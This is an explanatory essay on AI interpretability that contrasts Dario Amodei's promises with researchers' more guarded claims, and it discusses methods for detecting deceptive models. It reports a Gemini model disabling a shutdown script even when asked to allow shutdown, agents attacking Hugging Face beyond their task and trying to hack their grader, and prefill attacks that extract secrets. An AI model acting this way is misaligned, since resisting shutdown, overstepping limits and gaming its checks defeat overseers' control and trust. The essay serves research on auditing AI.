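# What AI leaders promise from interpretability and what its researchers claim

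## What interpretability is and how its aims came to differ

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In ordinary testing, a tester supplies inputs and studies the outputs. An interpretability researcher also records the numbers the model computes in between. The best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the internal components and steps that produce a behaviour.

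In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Many researchers describe narrower aims, such as auditing a model before its release or finding the cause of a known fault. A method that works well for one of these aims may be of little use for another.

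### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

When a character in a video game speaks a line, a programmer put it there and another programmer can find it. The code of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, contains no such lines and mostly describes multiplication and addition. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than chosen by a person. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text.

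Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explained in October 2023 that developers know exactly what arithmetic a model performs but cannot tell why it produces the behaviour they see. This makes faults hard to diagnose and fix, and safety hard to certify.

The arithmetic happens in neurons, small units that each combine many incoming numbers into one outgoing number, the neuron's activation. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had first hoped that each would stand for one thing, so that a list of active neurons would read like a list of topics. In one small language model, Anthropic found a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web-browser requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can learn very little from the fact that it is active.

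### Features, and how to find them

Superposition became the standard explanation. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the idea on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A lay account, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, shows how two neurons can hold five concepts, each at one corner of a pentagon. For example, neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 mean "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 mean "apple". If "dog" and "heart", another of the five, are active together, their combined activity may look like "apple". A network can therefore store concepts this way only if most of them are absent most of the time, so that clashes are rare.

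On this view, the natural unit of study is the feature, a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept a person can name. The activations of 512 neurons, for example, are a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature is the direction in which its concept moves that point.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations, x, and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

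x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's current strength. In the basic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few active features have to account for each state of the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which was which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

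The features in the dictionary have no labels at first, so their names are guesses, which can be good or bad. A person reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names it, or another language model drafts a name and researchers check how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

Two simpler tools matter as much in practice. One is the probe, a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property chosen beforehand. In an example from Astral Codex Ten in September 2026, a researcher builds a probe for cats by averaging the model's activations on many texts about cats and treating the result as the cat direction. Activity close to that direction on a new text suggests that cats are involved. Probes take little compute, but they are only as good as the examples used to build them. Researchers can use them to detect a concept but not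 to learn what the model does with it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activity. In May 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question. Such demonstrations test whether a feature helps produce the model's output or is merely active when a topic appears in the text. If amplifying the feature changes the output in the predicted way, the feature is at least part of the mechanism that produces it.

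### From Dallas to Austin

An explanation needs the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a group of connected features that together do a job. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. He says a "located within" circuit causes the "Dallas" feature to activate a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

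Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They wanted to know whether the model reaches the answer in two steps or has memorised a similar sentence. They first built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how features influenced one another on the way to the answer, removed the minor ones, and grouped the rest by meaning. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the expected two-step chain.

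A graph of a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

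This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route, and Amodei's version leaves this shortcut out. Lindsey and colleagues stress that all their diagrams simplify heavily, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the work takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

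### Four tasks of increasing difficulty

People who disagree about what interpretability can do are often talking about different tasks. Four of these tasks differ in how much of the model an answer has to cover.

Explaining one output is the least demanding aim. The Dallas study is an example, with a causal path from one prompt to one answer that held up in experimental tests. Such an explanation can be useful even if it is partial, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the next prompt.

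Finding the cause of a known fault requires more, because the explanation must hold for a whole class of outputs and distinguish the bad ones from the good. For example, Anthropic traced some cases of hallucination, the confident invention of facts, to a circuit that makes Claude decline to answer by default. Features for familiar names switch this circuit off, which is why Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Claude can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has no other information about the person. The researchers induced the fault by artificially activating the "known answer" features, which made Claude claim quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Researchers studying a known fault have a place to start looking, and they can confirm their diagnosis by repairing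 the fault.

Both advantages disappear when the task is to find unknown faults. With no symptom to start from, researchers have to search everything the model might do, and they will miss any fault that their tools fail to represent. Their findings are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet and pointed out that its presence meant only that the model could flatter people, not that it would. A model trained on a lot of text about deception will have features for deception, whether or not it deceives. Researchers therefore have to work out whether a feature reflects how the model tends to behave or only a concept it has learned.

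Amodei describes an auditing experiment in which a "red team" deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several "blue teams" had to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But unlike someone auditing a new model, they knew there was a flaw to find.

Certifying that no serious fault remains is even harder, because the evidence is that a search found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. If a model has a serious fault with probability p before the audit, and the audit would catch it with probability d and raises no false alarms, then the probability of a fault after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). For example, if p is 10%, a clean result from an audit that catches 30% of serious faults lowers the probability only to about 7%, while one from an audit that catches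 95% lowers it to below 1%. An auditor can estimate d by planting faults, but real ones may be harder to catch, and nobody knows by how much.

Lindsey and colleagues place their own method near the weak end. They thought it might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that failing to find any should reduce suspicion of a model only very modestly. Better coverage takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training the model had. Even a complete list of parts might not be enough. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (October 2026) reports a worry of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could also play a part in something dangerous when it fires together with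 one for socks. Certifying a model is harder than finding a fault in it because certification has to rule out all such combinations.

### From car detectors to the present

The field began with image models, where its early hopes were nearly met. By Amodei's account, researchers between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that detected cars and others that detected wheels, and could show that the car detector responded to wheels beneath the car. Olah led much of this work at Google and then at OpenAI, and continued it at Anthropic, where the team began studying language models in 2021. They soon found mechanisms for copying and for continuing a sequence. They also found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of concepts, and superposition delayed the work for a while.

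Sparse autoencoders seemed to break the deadlock in 2023, when more than one group arrived at them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) appeared in September, a month before Anthropic's result. Anthropic wrote then that the next main obstacle was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". By May 2024 the engineering had advanced enough for the company to extract millions of features from a commercial model, though it conceded that these were a small subset of the model's features and that it had yet to show they were useful for safety.

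Disappointment followed in 2024 and 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different maps, features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague (a feature for God might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection), and the new maps generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work such as lie detection. That last criticism may be too sweeping. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the research, attributes part of the disagreement between studies to their different tasks and experimental set-ups, and finds that like-for-like comparisons are still needed. It also separates two questions that early enthusiasts had treated as one, whether a person can read a feature and whether the feature reflects how the model computes its answer.

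The Dallas study appeared in March 2025 and Amodei's essay in April, both in the middle of this slump. Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating how ready their methods were for safety audits. A month later Amodei, their chief executive, announced the 2027 goal. The warning was about the tools of 2025, so it does not contradict a goal set for two years later, but the two statements show how much the emphasis could differ within one company.

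Since then the aims have diverged more openly. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction, and many researchers now practise what they call pragmatic interpretability. They apply partial understanding to current safety tasks and judge their work by measured results. Others still pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims for a near-complete and trustworthy account of how a model works. They received some encouragement on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning after all. Hindustan Times noted that it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most capable models.

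## The leaders' case: a reliable check before AI becomes too powerful

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on 24 April 2025. He assumes that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can still influence the order in which things happen: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wants people to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He makes some claims about how far that understanding will get, and by when, much more strongly than others.

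### A goal, a bet and an aspiration

Amodei states the 2027 goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", in half a sentence of a passage urging researchers to join the field. He gives no probability of success. He also does not define "most" or "problems", which makes it hard to check whether the company has succeeded.

He "would bet strongly" that, if interpretability continues on its current trajectory, it will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He calls this a true "MRI for AI". Counting from April 2025, that means between 2030 and 2035.

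Anthropic hopes eventually to examine state-of-the-art models with what Amodei calls a "brain scan", though he sets no date for it. The scan would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Researchers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI, first to diagnose a disease and then, after prescribing a drug, to check whether the treatment is working. Amodei thinks such scans will probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

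The medical comparison makes these claims hard to tell apart. Amodei uses the MRI comparison for both the bet and the brain scan, so a reader could reasonably take the 5 to 10 years to apply to both. He also uses it near the start of the essay for something much stronger, an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is the aim of ambitious interpretability. A hospital MRI doesn't fully reveal how the brain works, and a doctor can use one to find a tumour without knowing that.

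The goal's deadline is also odd, because it comes at least three years before the bet's. Amodei may think that detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing even very advanced AI, or Anthropic may have set a target that he thought it would probably miss, as companies often do. He doesn't say which, but the later date is the only one he said he would bet on.

### Why testing behaviour is not enough

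The case for looking inside a model begins with how it is trained. Amodei argues that because developers do not design a model's internal mechanisms, training could give it an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power that nobody built in.

Anthropic looks for deceit by questioning its models and watching what they do, as any developer could. But deceit is the one fault that would make a model's answers untrustworthy. Amodei compares this method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell the questioner something, but it is obviously unreliable.

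Even a mediocre check of a model's internals would be valuable if it caught some of the deceitful models that behavioural tests miss. To use invented numbers, suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being deceitful, and that a behavioural test would expose only one deceitful model in ten because the rest behave well under questioning. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceitful falls only to about 9%. More tests of the same kind may add little, since a model that can fool one can probably fool the next. But if researchers also examined the model's internals, and this caught half of the deceitful models that passed the behavioural test, a clean result would bring the chance below 5%.

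Amodei makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers can filter dangerous requests, but the number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and developers can discover one only by trying it. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how a prompt gets at it, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Blocking all of them is a very strong claim, although he qualifies it with "might."

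Interpretability could also settle a political argument about whether AI will deceive people or seek power, as well as diagnosing models. In April 2025 Amodei thought that nobody had solid evidence of either behaviour in truly real-world scenarios. Experimenters had induced models to lie, but under somewhat artificial training. That left "vague theoretical arguments", which some people found thoroughly compelling and others found laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence, because researchers could catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought.

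He lists some less dramatic benefits. The law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Biologists could learn from the patterns a model finds in DNA and protein data. If people came to think that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, they would need evidence other than the systems' own reports, since developers might accidentally train a model to pretend to be okay.

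### What would make internal evidence trustworthy

Amodei makes the argument most carefully in a footnote, where he compares interpretability to a test set. Researchers keep the examples in a test set out of training so that a model's score on them reflects what it can do rather than what it has memorised. Training might reward a model for appearing well-behaved, and examining its internals would provide an independent check, as long as training had not affected that evidence too.

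He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the features or circuits that researchers find, because the model could then learn to produce reassuring ones. He also says they should avoid checking the diagnosis too often during one training run, because each time they adjust the training after a bad reading, a little information about the test leaks into the model.

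The second rule fits poorly with the comparison to a doctor, who scans, treats and scans again. Amodei evidently saw the difficulty, since he attaches the footnote to that passage. A developer can follow his advice by scanning less often, but then loses some of the repeated checking that makes the medical comparison attractive.

Independent evidence can also be poor. A deceitful model's internals help an auditor only if the deceit appears there in a form the auditor's tools can detect. Amodei gives no general reason why it must, and relies instead on results researchers had recently obtained.

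### The race

Those results had changed Amodei's mind about what was feasible. A year earlier, he writes, nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a language model or trace its thoughts. By April 2025 researchers had done both. They had found circuits that a model uses to plan ahead for rhymes in a poem and to share concepts across languages, and the auditing experiment with a planted fault had gone well. He felt that the field was "on the verge" of a major breakthrough.

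Amodei worried that AI would become too powerful before interpretability could provide a reliable check. He expected that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, defines this "country of geniuses" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that last days or weeks, and running as millions of copies.

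If powerful AI came in 2027 and the MRI in 2030, people would have powerful AI for three years before they had the MRI. The gap could be larger or smaller, since 2027 is an early date for powerful AI and 2030 is the earliest year of the bet. But the possibility of such a gap explains the essay's title. Amodei wanted more researchers to enter the field and other companies to spend more on it, and he hoped governments could help give the research more time.

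He thought that progress would help even if the work was not finished in time. Each advance would improve people's ability to look inside models and diagnose their problems, and so raise the odds that powerful AI goes well. The work could therefore be worth doing even if Anthropic misses its goal. But he does not compare interpretability with other kinds of safety work, so his argument does not show that it would be a better use of an additional researcher's time.

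### The hedges in the same essay

The essay itself contains several reasons to doubt the goal. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, researchers had found about 3% at best, and he adds that the company's most capable models are more complicated still. Researchers had also traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

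His most damaging concession is that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be a gap between abstract theory and practical value. Anthropic had only begun to close that gap, with experiments such as the one with the planted fault. He calls the task ahead "Herculean" and notes that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

Most of these hedges are about how much work remains. If researchers have found only 3% of the features, they can look for more, and Anthropic was already trying to automate the slow work of tracing circuits by hand. Amodei says much less about whether features are the right things to look for. Researchers were already growing more doubtful that they are, and more computation will not necessarily remove that doubt.

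Anthropic also had a business interest in the outcome. Amodei says the company will try to apply interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explained decisions. He tells competitors to invest more in interpretability if they don't want that to happen. He also mentions that Anthropic is investing in interpretability startups, and he advertises jobs on its own team. None of this makes his argument wrong, but a chief executive who is recruiting researchers and hopes to sell the product has reasons to sound optimistic. His feeling of being on the verge of success therefore deserves less weight than his numbers.

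### From speeding up research to slowing down AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei was much surer that the danger was real. He now saw "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and his examples included deception, blackmail and scheming. He still rejected the idea that training inevitably produces a model that seeks power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

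The two essays can be reconciled. In 2025 he denied only that there was solid evidence from real-world scenarios, and the misaligned behaviour he described in 2026 occurred in Anthropic's models during testing. He also warned that a problem might arise in training but not show up in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. That strengthens the case for an internal check, since behavioural tests are then unreliable even for a model that isn't trying to fool anyone.

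Amodei gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that there was "essentially no talk about alignment at all". This is slight evidence about Amodei's priorities, because an interviewer chooses many of the topics.

The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down to deal with risk, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In April 2025 he had been "quite skeptical" that they could do so, even within democratic countries, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He now thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He had mainly wanted to speed up interpretability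 in its race with AI capabilities, and now he also wanted to slow capabilities down.

He says he was persuaded by the growing use of AI to build better AI and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In 2025 he had said that "truly compelling evidence" of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and he had expected that evidence to come from interpretability. But the incident that persuaded him was visible in the agents' behavior, without looking inside the models.

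The September essay still includes interpretability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists it among four things that a slower pace would help, alongside "operational excellence", alignment, and testing and evaluation. Ball's blog post about the essay, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), lists the same four and describes interpretability as usable almost like an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei, in Spanish, as writing that people at Anthropic still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models.

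Amodei kept the aspiration and still admitted how far away it was. It is less clear whether he still aims for 2027. Neither The Indian Express nor Ball mentions that date in summarising what he wrote about interpretability, but a summary can easily leave out a date, so this is not enough to conclude that he has dropped the goal. Interpretability has lost prominence, though, going from the subject of a whole essay to one of four uses for extra time.

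In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, "how well we can look inside it" and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Interpretability is not one of the five, though an auditor could use it under several of them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a critic, paraphrases Amodei's position as the view that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The paraphrase omits the clause about looking inside the model.

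Anthropic's own first step adds very little time for research of any kind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this offer inadequate. Amodei describes it as a small first step and an experiment, but two weeks per model is far less than the extra year or two he asked for in September.

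### What other companies' leaders have said

Leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made more modest claims. Frontier Voices' *Interpretability*, an unsigned summary of public statements from the three companies, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a different strategy in October 2025. OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its researchers don't supervise parts of this text during training. They hope the text will keep reflecting the model's real reasoning if nobody rewards the model for thinking "good thoughts".

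Pachocki called this a kind of interpretability, but it is a black-box method because it uses the text a model writes rather than the computations that produce the text. Still, like Amodei in his footnote, he wants a source of evidence that training has not taught the model to fake. Pachocki described the source he proposed as "somewhat fragile". By his account, this is why ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning. Showing it in full would expose it to their feedback and eventually make it unreliable as evidence.

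Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, shares Amodei's worry about deceit. According to Frontier Voices, he is particularly concerned that a model could realise its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately get around the safeguards. But the safety paper he and his colleagues published in April 2025, the same month as Amodei's essay, presents interpretability as one of several layers. The others include monitoring, debate between AI systems to evaluate their answers, and a training method that keeps an AI's plans understandable to people. With several layers, no single one has to detect most problems.

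Some earlier statements from OpenAI have little to do with safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, argued that interpretability is "not only about trust" and also helps researchers debug models and design better ones. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled a 2017 network that was trained only to predict the next character of a text but developed a single neuron that could tell positive from negative sentiment. That result helped convince the company that building larger models would work. These remarks support Amodei's view that interpretability has commercial value, but they also suggest that interpretability could speed up the AI progress he wants it to overtake.

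Frontier Voices records no dated target for interpretability from a leader of either company. Judging by its summary, only Amodei has set one, though a secondary source could have missed a remark in an interview.

### How the press shortened the claim

Press coverage began to blur the distinctions between Amodei's claims within a day. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, starts with a nearly accurate sentence about detecting most problems. But the word "decode" in the headline suggests understanding a model completely, which Amodei did not promise for 2027 or any other year.

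Even the article's accurate sentence leaves out interpretability. Gülen writes that Anthropic aims to detect most problems, whereas Amodei's goal was for interpretability to be able to detect them. If the company caught most problems by ordinary testing in 2027, it would meet the goal as Gülen describes it but not as Amodei did. The article also says "brain scans" could take five to ten years. Amodei gave no date for the brain scan, and where he mentioned 5 to 10 years, he was betting strongly on success within that time, which is a more confident claim than saying that something could take that long.

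Coverage of the later essays also misstates what Amodei wrote. According to the title of Ball's post, Amodei wants two more years to understand his models. Amodei actually wrote of a year or two to advance alignment, and understanding was one of four areas, which Ball lists correctly later in the post. Infobae is too pessimistic. It quotes Amodei's remark about a tiny fraction, then reports him as saying there is no map, although Anthropic has had a partial map of one of its models since 2024.

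## The modest case: one tool among several for auditing and debugging

Many of the people who build interpretability tools expect them to be useful but not reliable. Neel Nanda put this view plainly in May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, when he argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He was writing in a personal capacity rather than for Google DeepMind, and he was arguing against an opinion he used to hold. He had believed that interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, and even that it was the only one. (At first he read the stronger claim into Amodei's essay too, and then corrected himself.)

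Nanda accepts that a deceitful model's answers are untrustworthy and that its internal computations look much harder to fake. But he thinks people who conclude from this that interpretability is the answer forget to hold it to the strict standard they apply to behavioural tests. His own standard for "highly reliable" is perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any method will meet it for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

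### Why the tools will miss things

The methods make errors. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity only approximately and leaves the rest unexplained, and the labels given to its features may not be quite accurate. Nanda expects simpler tools to fall short too. One reader noted that probes from Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, had reportedly detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations and on new generations of models, though he thought they might for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

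Researchers also have no ground truth to check their explanations against. A person can check a program's label for a photograph by looking at the photograph, but nobody has an answer key for what a language model was computing. An intervention like those in the Dallas experiment can show that an explanation is at least partly right, but not how much it leaves out.

It is also hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. If an auditor finds no deception, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also asks how much of the model the auditor would have to understand: 90%, 99% or 99.99%. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for no more than about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain.

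Nanda is less confident than these arguments may suggest. He calls forecasting research progress "a highly questionable endeavour", and he makes an exception to his arguments for research by AI systems. He thinks it reasonably likely that AI will be able to do the equivalent of thousands of years of brilliant interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and he doesn't feel able to predict what that would produce. Amodei expects similar AI systems, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". So the two may disagree more about how far human researchers can take interpretability than about what it could eventually achieve.

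### A portfolio of imperfect checks

Nanda thinks testers can do much more with black-box methods than ask a model questions. He does not recommend going back to questioning alone, because models can already tell when somebody is testing them and may behave well only during the test. Testers can also have another model read the chain of thought for signs of bad intent, or edit the chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. They can put the same questions to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers. They can train misleading beliefs into a model, or build honeypots, which are situations designed to trick it into revealing its intentions.

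None of these methods is reliable, so Nanda recommends a portfolio of them, with interpretability as one part. A portfolio helps less if its methods tend to fail on the same models. Suppose, for illustration, that each check misses 30% of deceitful models. If the misses are independent, three checks together miss fewer than 3%, and six miss fewer than one in a thousand, which is about his standard for high reliability. But if every check misses the same models, six checks still miss 30%.

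A model that recognises when it is being tested may well fool several black-box checks at once. Evidence from its internals is more likely to fail for different reasons, and this is much of what Nanda thinks interpretability can contribute. He does not expect the portfolio of methods to be reliable against superintelligence, because nobody can reason well about how a system far smarter than people would evade it. He is more hopeful about using it on the powerful but less capable systems that would come first. Even for those, interpretability is probably not his first choice, because he thinks monitoring the chain of thought would bring easier gains.

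Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda's view more starkly when introducing him. Wiblin said that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability that Nanda once dreamed of "is probably dead", and that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team has used more guarded language.

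### What Google DeepMind gave up

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, explained how the team had acted on these doubts. Over the previous year, the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now worked on problems it thought people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) to turn out well.

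The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own work. Superposition remained unsolved, especially where a model spreads a concept across several layers. Causal experiments gave unclear results because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one. Models had also become harder to study. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning and uses software tools performs a much more complicated computation than one that completes a sentence about Dallas.

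Google DeepMind's tentative explanation for the field's partial success is that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb, which also matter for its performance. On this account, researchers had made progress on the legible structure but very little on the rules of thumb. If that is right, they can often explain the main reason for a behaviour but have little basis for ruling out exceptions.

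The team can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment, and it does not want everyone to stop doing it. But it thinks the next researcher to choose a project would do more good with pragmatic work, partly because it wants results within about ten years and particularly values work that would help if AGI came in two to five. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. It listed Amodei among the names associated with the approach, even though his "MRI for AI" is much closer to the vision that Nanda's team had dropped.

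The change also broadened the meaning of "interpretability". The team used to study a model's internals to understand its behaviour. It now accepts work that either uses internals or aims at understanding, such as steering a model through its internals without understanding it, or explaining a model by reading its chain of thought. The team says this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the label doesn't matter. It does matter for judging promises about interpretability, because finding a fault in a model's written reasoning is no evidence that anyone can find faults by examining its internals.

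### Proxy tasks

The Google DeepMind team worries most that researchers easily fool themselves. A beautiful explanation of a model's internals can be wrong, or true but useless. The team therefore wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, and the proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Success at a good proxy task would change researchers' minds about how close they are to the real goal.

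A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, word by word, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it could reconsider fairly well by itself. This suggested that the base model already had the skill and needed to learn only when to use it.

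The researchers tested the idea by building a hybrid. The base model wrote the text. They used the reasoning model only to determine when to turn back, and then steered the base model to do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is much better evidence than a plausible story about features, because the hybrid would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong.

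The obvious danger is Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop being good measures once people optimise for them. The team gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, regards this as the main risk of the approach. The team proposes to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. This depends on researchers noticing the divergence, which is hard when the goal concerns models that do not exist yet.

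One commenter on the post gave the example of a "prefill attack", in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This can get current models to reveal secrets, but the commenter expected it to stop working as models become more capable and learn to watch for it. A comparison on today's models could then favour a method that will soon fail. The commenter proposed testing on models that researchers have deliberately made aware of prefill attacks. Someone replied that artificial models are acceptable for narrow tests like this one, but that real models are preferable wherever they show the problem, because discoveries about artificial models may not carry over.

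*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues, more harshly, that a field cannot judge its progress separately on understanding and on measured results, because the measured results will crowd out the understanding. Its example is a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced the description, and the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had. The hybrid model is a counterexample to the general claim, since its measured result was a test of the explanation. But the warning about incentives is fair, because scores are easier to compare than explanations, and a team under pressure to show progress will be tempted to settle for scores.

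### The simplest method first

Google DeepMind tells researchers to start with the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering, and to build something complicated only when these fail. It admits that interpretability researchers, including its own, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques.

Its best example is an investigation of a model that resisted being shut down. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer and warned it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. The computer also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled. Some models did so even when directly asked to allow the shutdown. This looks like an instinct for self-preservation, and a researcher could have spent months searching the model's internals for one.

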